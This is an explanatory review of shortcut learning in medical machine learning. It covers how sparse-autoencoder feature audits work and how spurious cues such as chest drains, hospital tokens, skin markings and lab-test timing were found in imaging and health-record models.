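# Finding spurious shortcuts inside models by inspecting their learned features

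## Shortcuts, confounders and dictionary features

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a task with cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but are not evidence for it. A well-known example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a plastic tube, called a drain, into the chest. The drain shows up clearly on later X-rays, so a classifier can score well by detecting it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that did much worse on patients without a drain. These patients most need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

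Developers would like to find such cues before a model is used on patients. One proposed method uses a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into thousands of more readable components. Developers then check which components drive the output. Judging this method requires some terms that the literature uses loosely.

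### Shortcut, confounder, artifact

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence for it and may fail elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a decision rule instead of a cue. Such a rule works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature irrelevant to the task. Under its definition, a shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation, so a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model does not use.

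A confounder is a variable that influences both a cue and the outcome, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. An artifact is a trace of how people recorded or processed the data, such as a note template, a line break or a marker burned into an image. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. This helped in training because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The token is an artifact that the model used as a shortcut. The hospital is the confounder because it determines which token appears and, through the patients it admits, how likely pneumonia is.

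The chest drain is a real object in the patient rather than a trace of record-keeping, and it accompanies the disease because the disease leads to the treatment, so this shortcut needs no confounder. Steinmann and colleagues point out more generally that dealing with confounders does not necessarily remove every shortcut, since a model can also predict a cause from its effect. They add that many machine-learning papers call the shortcut feature itself a "confounder", and they advise against it.

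Whether a cue is legitimate evidence or a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. In the same paper's example, the background of a bird photograph is irrelevant for classifying birds by their bodies but relevant for classifying them by habitat. A chest drain is a shortcut for a tool meant to find untreated pneumothorax, but a good cue for one meant to count treated cases. Data alone cannot settle which cues are legitimate, so any search for shortcuts needs a judgment from someone who knows the task.

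### Why a test set from the same source misses a shortcut

Developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so apart from chance variation, every correlation in one also appears in the other. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images of the same kind. When they broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give correct answers on test images of the same kind, so a good score cannot show which one the network has learned.

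Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation data developers use to pick a model's settings often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that depends on them looks good throughout development.

This argument applies to the overall score. If the source contains exceptions, such as collapsed lungs without a drain, someone can label them and score them separately, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the drain problem inside an ordinary test set. If there are no exceptions, or nobody looks for them, the test won't reveal the shortcut. External validation, which means testing on data from institutions that supplied none of the training data, helps when the cue doesn't predict the label in the same way there. It should expose reliance on the metal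 token but may well miss reliance on the drain, because other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains.

### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes a cue if someone can read the cue from its activations. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the cue from those activations. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same. Encoding is much easier to demonstrate, but it does not imply reliance.

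*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why a probe's success at reading a patient's race from a model doesn't show that the disease classifier uses race. The early layers of a neural network compute a set of features, and the last layer weighs them to produce a prediction. A probe learns its own weights, so it may read race from a combination of features that the disease classifier never forms.

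Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use separately. From the activations of six image models, they subtracted whatever a linear formula could predict from a patient attribute. They then trained a new classifier for each finding on what remained and recorded the drop in AUROC (a measure of ranking accuracy, explained below, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Patient sex was the easiest of the 24 attributes to read from the activations, with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute. Kim and colleagues call the result an association, since the subtraction may also remove image features that accompany heart failure.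 The subtraction also removes only linear traces, and a nonlinear probe could still read sex from the edited activations with an AUROC of 0.97.

The requirement that "everything else stays the same" is the hard part of the definition of reliance. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, gives the example of a résumé screener. Swapping the applicant's gender should leave the score unchanged, but the test is fair only if the swap changes nothing else in the résumé. Nobody can X-ray the same chest at the same moment with and without a drain, which is one reason researchers edit the activations instead.

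### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an activation vector rarely stands for one recognizable concept. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives medical readers the usual explanation, superposition: the model stores many concepts in overlapping sets of numbers, so "heart failure" is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these concepts. It describes each activation vector with a few active entries from a much larger dictionary and rebuilds the vector from that description.

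In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, h is the activation vector at one layer for one piece of the input, such as a word. An encoder turns h into a list z of feature strengths, one for each dictionary entry:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Here W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

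ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j, a fixed vector in activation space. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following sum small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features and so pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. The objective has no term for readability or for the label the model predicts, and any readability in the features is a by-product of sparsity.

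The L1 penalty makes training shrink every active feature a little. Suppose a feature's true strength is 3, its direction has length one, and λ is 0.2. Lowering the strength to 2.9 adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error but saves 0.02 in penalty. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with the TopK rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). They keep the k largest strengths, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone. The rule also fixes the number of active features directly. It works for images as well as text. For a chest X-ray model whose activations have 768 numbers, Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary with 12,288 entries and k = 64.

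An invented example with four features and h = (3, 1, 0.2) shows the arithmetic. The offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each feature's strength is the inner product of h with that feature's direction.

| Feature | Most active on | Direction | Strength after ReLU | After TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tubes crossing the chest | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
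| 2 | Edge of a collapsed lung | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Text burned into the image | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | Electrocardiogram leads | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3d₁ + 1d₂ = (3, 1, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 0.2), is the faint trace of the burned-in text, which the dictionary has dropped but the original model still has. A shortcut represented only in the remainder has no feature to inspect. The remainder is not negligible in real dictionaries. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations of a small language model.

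### Removing and adding a feature

Ablation subtracts one feature's contribution from the activation and passes the result on to the rest of the model:

h′ = h − zⱼdⱼ

To remove several features, one subtracts the sum of their contributions. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, apply this formula to a model that predicts deaths from hospital notes. They subtract from h itself and not from the reconstruction ĥ, because replacing h with ĥ would also discard the remainder and mix the two effects. Steering goes the other way and adds a chosen amount α of the feature's direction:

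h′ = h + αdⱼ

Suppose the rest of the model in the example computes a pneumothorax score of 2h₁ + h₂ + 0.5h₃, which gives 7.1. Ablating the tube feature lowers the score to 1.1, while ablating the collapsed-lung feature lowers it only to 6.1, so this classifier relies mostly on the tube. Steering an image without a tube, (0, 1, 0.2), by three units of the tube direction raises its score from 1.1 to 7.1. Suppose a second classifier computes h₂ + 0.5h₃ from the same activations. The tube feature is just as strong and a probe would find it just as easily, but ablating it doesn't change the score. A linear score like these has zero reliance on a direction exactly when its weights have an inner product of zero with that direction.

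Ablating thousands of features one at a time is slow, so Mu and Chen instead multiply each feature's strength by the slope of the score along that feature's direction. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all features. In the example, this gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the tube, the same drop that ablation produced. In a real network, the product only approximates the drop, but its ranking of features correlated at 0.976 with the ranking from true ablation over 30 test documents.

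### The audit, step by step

Published audits differ in detail but mostly follow the same order, and every step depends on an assumption.

1. Train the dictionary on the model's activations at a chosen layer, leaving the model unchanged. This assumes that the layer represents the cue along one or a few directions and that the dictionary has entries for them. Retraining can give a different dictionary: Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, found that only 21% of features reappeared across random seeds in a model of health records.

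2. Rank the features and keep as many as someone can inspect. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. Marks and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on a classifier's output, which left 67. A ranking by link to the label assumes that whatever goes with the label is what the model uses, and a feature can top such a list without affecting the output at all.

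3. Label the features. In automated labeling a language model describes each feature from the inputs that activate it most, on the assumption that the strongest examples represent the rest. Labels can come out too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well.

4. Judge which features are spurious. Marks and colleagues did this by hand for a classifier of professions and rejected 55 of the 67, among them features tied to female-associated language. Fel and colleagues had a language model score each feature from 0 to 10. Either way the judge must know what real evidence looks like, and a shortcut that resembles a medical finding could easily pass.

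5. Ablate or steer the suspects to test reliance. This assumes that the edit changes the cue alone and that the chosen features carry all of it. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed an aircraft classifier's predicted class, apparently because the evidence was spread over several features and image regions. A null result for a single feature is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the cue.

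An audit that stops after the fourth step has shown encoding at most, unless its ranking already estimated effects on the output.

### AUROC and worst-group accuracy

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two patients with the disease score 0.9 and 0.4 and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC averages over all pairs, it can hide poor performance on a subgroup. The drain classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one.

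Worst-group accuracy avoids the averaging. It sorts cases by label and by whether the cue is present, computes accuracy in each of the four cells, and reports the lowest. Here are invented results for 1,000 X-rays:

| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 152 of 160 correct (95%) | 12 of 40 correct (30%) |
| No pneumothorax | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 741 of 780 correct (95%) |

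Overall accuracy is 91.3% and worst-group accuracy is 30%. The classifier does well when the drain and the disease are both present or both absent, and badly when only one is present, as a drain shortcut would produce. Patients without a drain may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see, so this pattern does not quite prove that the classifier relies on the drain.

The informative cells tend to contain few cases. Fel and colleagues tested on 25 patients per cell, so each patient changes a cell's accuracy by four percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that the shortage of such cases in validation data made the choice of model settings unreliable. The table also requires a label for the cue on every image, so someone has to suspect the drain before making the table. Dictionary features might take over the step of suggesting which cues to check.

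## How shortcuts were discovered in medical imaging

Researchers found the best-known shortcuts in medical imaging by testing models at other hospitals, reviewing errors, matching patients on hospital records, editing images, or covering parts of them. None of these methods used feature dictionaries, and they differ in how much researchers had to suspect beforehand.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

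*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the metal token that revealed which hospital an X-ray came from. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia; the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did; and a network in Indiana, where 1.0% did. A research model trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

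Part of the explanation was already visible without the Indiana data. On Mount Sinai patients alone the same model scored 0.805, and on NIH patients alone 0.733. The pooled score was higher because it also compares patients across hospitals, and there it helps a lot to know the hospital. If a model uses only one cue, which is either present or absent, and tied pairs count as half right, then

AUROC = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀)

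where p₁ is the share of positive cases with the cue and p₀ is the share of negative cases with it. Let the cue be "taken at Mount Sinai". In the pooled data, 91.5% of X-rays with pneumonia came from there, against 20.1% of those without, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images for a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

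Separate networks could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai cases, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used that information. The evidence that it did comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only how the pneumonia cases in the training data were divided between the two hospitals. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on internal images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

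Most parts of an image could reveal its source, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Training at one hospital would not have been safe either. A network could separate portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could have used the department to help predict pneumonia. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterward.

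The external result is weaker evidence than the prevalence experiment. Indiana had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the score of 0.815 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885. Models trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labeled as pneumonia more liberally, which by itself can lower scores at other hospitals.

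### COVID-19 and two separate collections

Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from one collection of X-rays that were all positive and another that were all negative, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built research versions of these detectors. Their positives were 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and their negatives came from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, where one research team had published both the positives and the negatives, and tested them on the first set. These models failed in the same way, so drawing both collections from one region had not prevented the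 problem.

DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of this drop. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not explain it. They also considered that images in scientific papers may show more obvious disease than images that hospitals label by a laboratory test. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

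An external test can show that something is wrong without showing which cue is responsible. To find candidate cues, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the diaphragm, the image edges and the letters that mark left and right. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease does, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

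Neither method isolates a single cue. A highlighted shoulder might matter for its position, its brightness or something else, and the generative networks change everything at once. So the researchers edited images by hand. Swapping the left-right marker between a positive and a negative image moved the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and moved them more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region up to the top edge, which imitates a difference in how patients were positioned, also raised the predicted odds.

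Some cues have no location that a map could highlight. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) suspected two such cues, overall contrast and sharpness, which vary with scanners and image processing. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves, altered the sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart, so that it could learn only sharpness. They trained a contrast detector the same way. They then applied both detectors to COVID-19 datasets, where an AUROC far from 0.5 means that positives and negatives differ in that property. In the public dataset COVIDx, sharpness alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.84, and contrast alone with 0.81. Three datasets curated by medical professionals gave values between 0.45 and 0.56.

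A model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on those three datasets. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months. That model scored 0.78 on Henry Ford images and 0.75 to 0.79 on images from elsewhere, so choosing by internal score would have favored the model that did worse on outside images.

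### Chest drains and the review of errors

The discovery of the drain shortcut began when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the false positives and false negatives of a research model trained on the NIH X-rays. Pneumothorax cases without a drain were very common among the false negatives. A radiologist then labeled which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so that cases with and without them could be scored separately, and found drains in 80% of the cases.

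This route does not require a list of suspected shortcuts, but the reviewer must recognize a drain and know that it is a treatment, and the pattern must be common enough to notice. The discovery may have been partly prompted, since Zech and colleagues had warned the year before that a pneumothorax model might learn to detect drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They grouped the pneumothorax cases by the model's internal activations and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. A person would still have to look at the groups to work out what distinguishes them. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure didn't separate the known subgroups in a useful way. The procedure resembles feature inspection but is cruder. Fel and colleagues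 later used the drain as a known shortcut for testing a dictionary.

### Hip fractures and matched patients

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used about 23,600 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of them with a fracture, along with hospital records of five patient traits and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the image. Image models predicted all 19 variables better than chance. They identified the scanner model perfectly, and they predicted whether a doctor had ordered the image as a priority about as well as they predicted the fracture (0.79 against 0.78).

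To test whether the model relied on the recorded variables, the researchers changed the comparison group without altering the images. They matched each of the 207 X-rays with a fracture in the test set to one without a fracture from a patient with similar values for those variables. If the model uses a variable that both groups now share, its score should fall.

| Variables matched between fracture and non-fracture images | AUROC of the fracture model |
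|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have missed the problem.

However, this model was especially prone to shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues trained only a simple classifier to detect fractures. Its inputs were ten numbers summarizing the activations of a network trained on everyday photographs. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so they may have retained little information about fractures. The team ran the same test on an Australian research model that first crops the image to the hip joint and keeps it at high resolution. Its AUROC was 0.99 with or without matching, although fewer recorded variables were available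 for the match. The dependence on hospital variables therefore seems specific to the first model and its data, and other models for the same task can be free of it.

Some of the matched variables, such as age and a recent fall, are real risk factors. But a doctor who treats the model's score as independent evidence from the image would count the patient's age twice, because the doctor already knows it. In a simulation of this error, Badgeley and colleagues combined the image score with the patient traits as if the two were independent and got an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

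### Skin lesions with and without the cue

The most direct evidence of reliance on a shortcut comes from skin cancer detection. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a commercial network approved as a medical device in Europe. Researchers photographed the same 130 skin lesions before and after drawing on the skin with a violet surgical marker. The network raised false alarms for 17 of the 107 benign moles when the skin was unmarked and for 58 when it was marked. After the researchers cropped the pictures to the lesion, three false alarms remained.

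The ink lowered AUROC only from 0.969 to 0.922, because it raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and so left much of their ranking intact. But the device reports a melanoma whenever a score exceeds a fixed threshold, so the higher scores made it misreport more moles as melanomas.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, repeated the test with scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras print onto the picture. They digitally added six scale bar designs to images of 130 lesions and ran the images through a commercial network, Moleanalyzer-pro. Without a scale bar, the network classified 87.9% of benign moles as benign. Four of the designs reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, so with at least one of them the network classified every benign mole as a melanoma.

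Because the lesion stays the same in these comparisons, they come close to meeting the definition of reliance, but they give less evidence of where the reliance came from. The marker study raises the possibility that melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often, but an unfamiliar object could also disturb a network that had never learned that association. For rulers, another model provides some evidence of a learned association. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant when a ruler was in the picture, because rulers had accompanied malignant lesions. The paired design also requires the most specific suspicion of all the methods, since someone must choose to test the ink or the ruler before taking the photographs.

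### Covering the anatomy

To test for shortcuts by masking images, the tester needs to know where the real evidence should be, but not what the shortcut is. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish dataset PadChest to study five findings. They trained research models on full images, on images without the lungs and on images with only the lungs. In the harshest version, they blacked out the whole rectangle containing the lungs.

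Models trained and tested on images with the lungs removed still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the remaining pixels contain more information than those three facts. Evaluating models trained on full images comes closer to testing whether models rely on the information outside the lungs. For all five findings, these models did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. On images with only lungs, their scores for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) were near or below chance.

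Part of this can be explained without shortcuts. Effusion collects at the edge of the lungs, where a tight mask can cut it off or leave it visible. An enlarged heart, another of the five findings, lies between the lungs. A model trained only on whole X-rays may also fail on a cutout just because it looks unfamiliar, and scores did recover considerably when Sourget and colleagues showed the full rectangle around the lungs. The pneumonia result is harder to explain in these ways, and the researchers take the consistent pattern across findings as a sign of spurious correlations, though masking doesn't identify them.

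Masking parts of an image can also miss a shortcut that lies inside the relevant region. Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc hidden, which gave no sign of a shortcut. But when they slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the images of one class only, the AUROC of the disc-only model rose to 1.0. The model's output depended on the size of the visible area, even though the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

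### Devices and race

In the most recent case, the experimenters created the correlation themselves. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves that come back. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) used images of 295 people, about half with narrowed leg arteries, taken on two units of the same commercial scanner model. Even after the researchers corrected for broken sensors and known noise patterns, a network could identify which unit took an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. With patches of only 3 by 3 millimeters, the AUROC was still 0.98.

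Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on subsets in which device and disease were correlated to a chosen degree. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no correlation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. If the two devices and the two health groups are equally large, a phi of 0.5 means that 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people were scanned on one of the devices. By the formula above, predicting disease from the device alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. The disease itself was hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77, so the shortcut was nearly as useful as the real signal and much easier to learn.

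A classifier trained with a correlation (phi) of −0.5 did well on test sets where the correlation was the same or stronger, and got steadily worse as the researchers weakened and then reversed it. Error rates already differed between the devices at a correlation strength of 0.25, which a small study recruiting at two sites could reach by accident. At full correlation, the predictions depended only on the device.

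When the training data contained no correlation, the classifier had similar error rates on both devices, but its early and middle layers still encoded which device had taken the image. A dictionary trained on one of those layers would probably contain device features whether or not the classifier relied on them. The two devices were also different versions of the scanner, so some of the differences between their images may come from the version. The same research group had earlier reported a shortcut based on patient sex in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025). In the 2026 data, the images depended more strongly on the device than on sex.

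*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. A disease classifier could therefore use race as a shortcut wherever race correlates with a diagnosis in the training data. The result does not show that any classifier does so, for the reason Glocker and colleagues gave about probes.

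### When external data share the shortcut

External validation exposed the hospital and COVID-19 shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that passing an external test does not rule out a shortcut, because the external data can share it. In the formula, the score falls only if p₁ − p₀ shrinks.

Testing a model at other hospitals could miss a shortcut that also works there, such as detecting the chest drains used to treat pneumothorax. Suppose drains appear in 80% of X-rays with pneumothorax, as in the NIH test set, and 5% of those without. A model that detects only drains would have an AUROC of 0.875, and would score about the same at every hospital with similar treatment practices. In an emergency department where patients have not yet been treated and nobody has a drain, its AUROC would fall to 0.5, which is no better than chance. Zech and colleagues made the same point in 2018, writing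 that models that exploit common medical practice may generalize well but have little clinical value.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for cues shared by their internal and external images. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in the external images as in the internal ones, and the difference in patient positioning between positives and negatives also appeared in the external images. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of performance that disappeared on external images, but not how much of the other half depended on shared cues. For sex and beam direction, they showed only that a model could use them. The case for positioning is stronger because they also had the edited images.

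A failed external test is also ambiguous, because hospitals differ in their patients, the severity of disease and how they define the label. It is still far better than no external test, but for a long time most developers skipped it. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 published studies of imaging AI included an external test.

### What exposed each shortcut

These are published discoveries, so we can't use them to estimate how many other shortcuts went unnoticed. They are probably skewed toward cues that a person can see and name, such as drains, rulers and markers. Researchers found the contrast and device noise shortcuts because they had set out to test for them. Only the two skin cancer studies tested approved or commercial products, which is too few to judge how often such products rely on shortcuts.

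| Cue | What exposed it | Prior suspicion needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, in pneumonia detection | External test, then training sets with altered pneumonia rates | That hospitals might differ | Zech and colleagues |
| Markers and positioning, in COVID-19 detection | External test, then saliency maps, generated images and manual edits | None about the cue for the external test; a specific cue for the edits | DeGrave and colleagues |
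| Contrast and sharpness, in COVID-19 datasets | Detectors trained on altered normal X-rays | The specific property | Zhang and colleagues |
| Chest drain, in pneumothorax detection | Review of errors, then relabeling | None in principle, but a reviewer with medical knowledge | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |
| Patient and hospital variables, in hip fracture detection | Metadata control through matched test sets | A list of candidates, with records for every image | Badgeley and colleagues |
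| Surgical ink, in melanoma detection | Photographs of the same lesion with and without ink | The specific cue | *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* |
| Scale bars, in melanoma detection | Scale bars added digitally to the same images | The specific cue | Winkler and colleagues |
| Unidentified cues outside the lungs | Masking | Where the real evidence should be | Sourget and colleagues |
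| Individual scanner, in photoacoustic imaging | Training and test sets with a chosen correlation | The specific cue | Bender and colleagues |

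## How documentation and billing practices get into clinical data

The shortcuts found in medical images often came from how hospitals handle patients. Written and coded records contain even more traces of hospital practice, since each entry exists only because someone ordered a test, filled in a template or billed for a diagnosis. Those decisions depend on the patient's health, but also on the time of day, the software and the payment rules. Most of the studies below examine the records rather than a trained model, so they show which cues a model could use but not which ones a particular model relies on.

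### The timing of laboratory tests

In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared laboratory test results with the circumstances in which doctors ordered the tests. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 common tests, they picked one result per patient at random and checked whether the patient was still listed as alive three years after that year ended.

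After adjustment for age, sex and race, the presence of a test order alone was associated with the odds of death for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which include cholesterol and prostate tests that the two hospitals typically order at routine checkups, they were less likely to die.

The time of the order could matter more than the result. These are the survival rates for the white blood cell count, a common test for infection:

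| Normal result | Survival | Abnormal result | Survival (low / high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 4 a.m. | 85.4% | Test at 4 p.m. | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Test on a Sunday | 87.8% | Test on a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of a blood test is associated with a patient's health even though it has no effect on health. Early-morning tests also come more often from patients staying in the hospital, which explains only part of the association.

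Agniel and colleagues then built two simple models for each test, one from its timing and one from its result. For 174 tests, at least one of the models improved on age, sex and race alone, and timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these (68%). Much of this advantage came from the interval between two consecutive tests. When the models used only one test, the result was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests and the hour or weekday for 118. The models were deliberately crude. One that included the patient's diagnoses and medications might gain less from timing, and some laboratory values do vary over the day.

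Agniel and colleagues consider timing useful information because an order at 4 a.m. reflects a doctor's judgment, which often isn't recorded in any other way. Using timing is fine for estimating life expectancy, but a tool meant to alert doctors would partly be alerting them to their own concern. It could also fail at a hospital that draws routine blood samples at 4 a.m. The researchers warn that a survival model built on such data might be useful only at the two hospitals it came from.

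Missing tests are informative too. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia and found that those in a high-risk class had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. Estimating the missing values does not necessarily hide this information from a model. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a recent model that uses a separately trained network to estimate missing values. The paper acknowledges that the prediction model can still partly recover which tests doctors ordered, and reports control analyses that measure how much this contributes.

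### Templates and copied text

Clinicians type only a small part of many notes. Much of the rest is copied or comes from templates, which insert standard sentences, for example about a normal physical examination, or lists pulled from elsewhere in the record. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in 60,127 notes from 2017 to 2022, using record software in their hospital's intensive care unit that logs the origin of every character. In notes by residents (doctors in training), 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates and 16% was typed or dictated. For the senior doctors who supervise them, the shares were 17%, 57% and 26%.

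Copying is just as common outside intensive care. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of all words belonged to such a run. The share was higher in records with more notes, so the amount of repetition alone is a rough sign of how much care a patient has needed.

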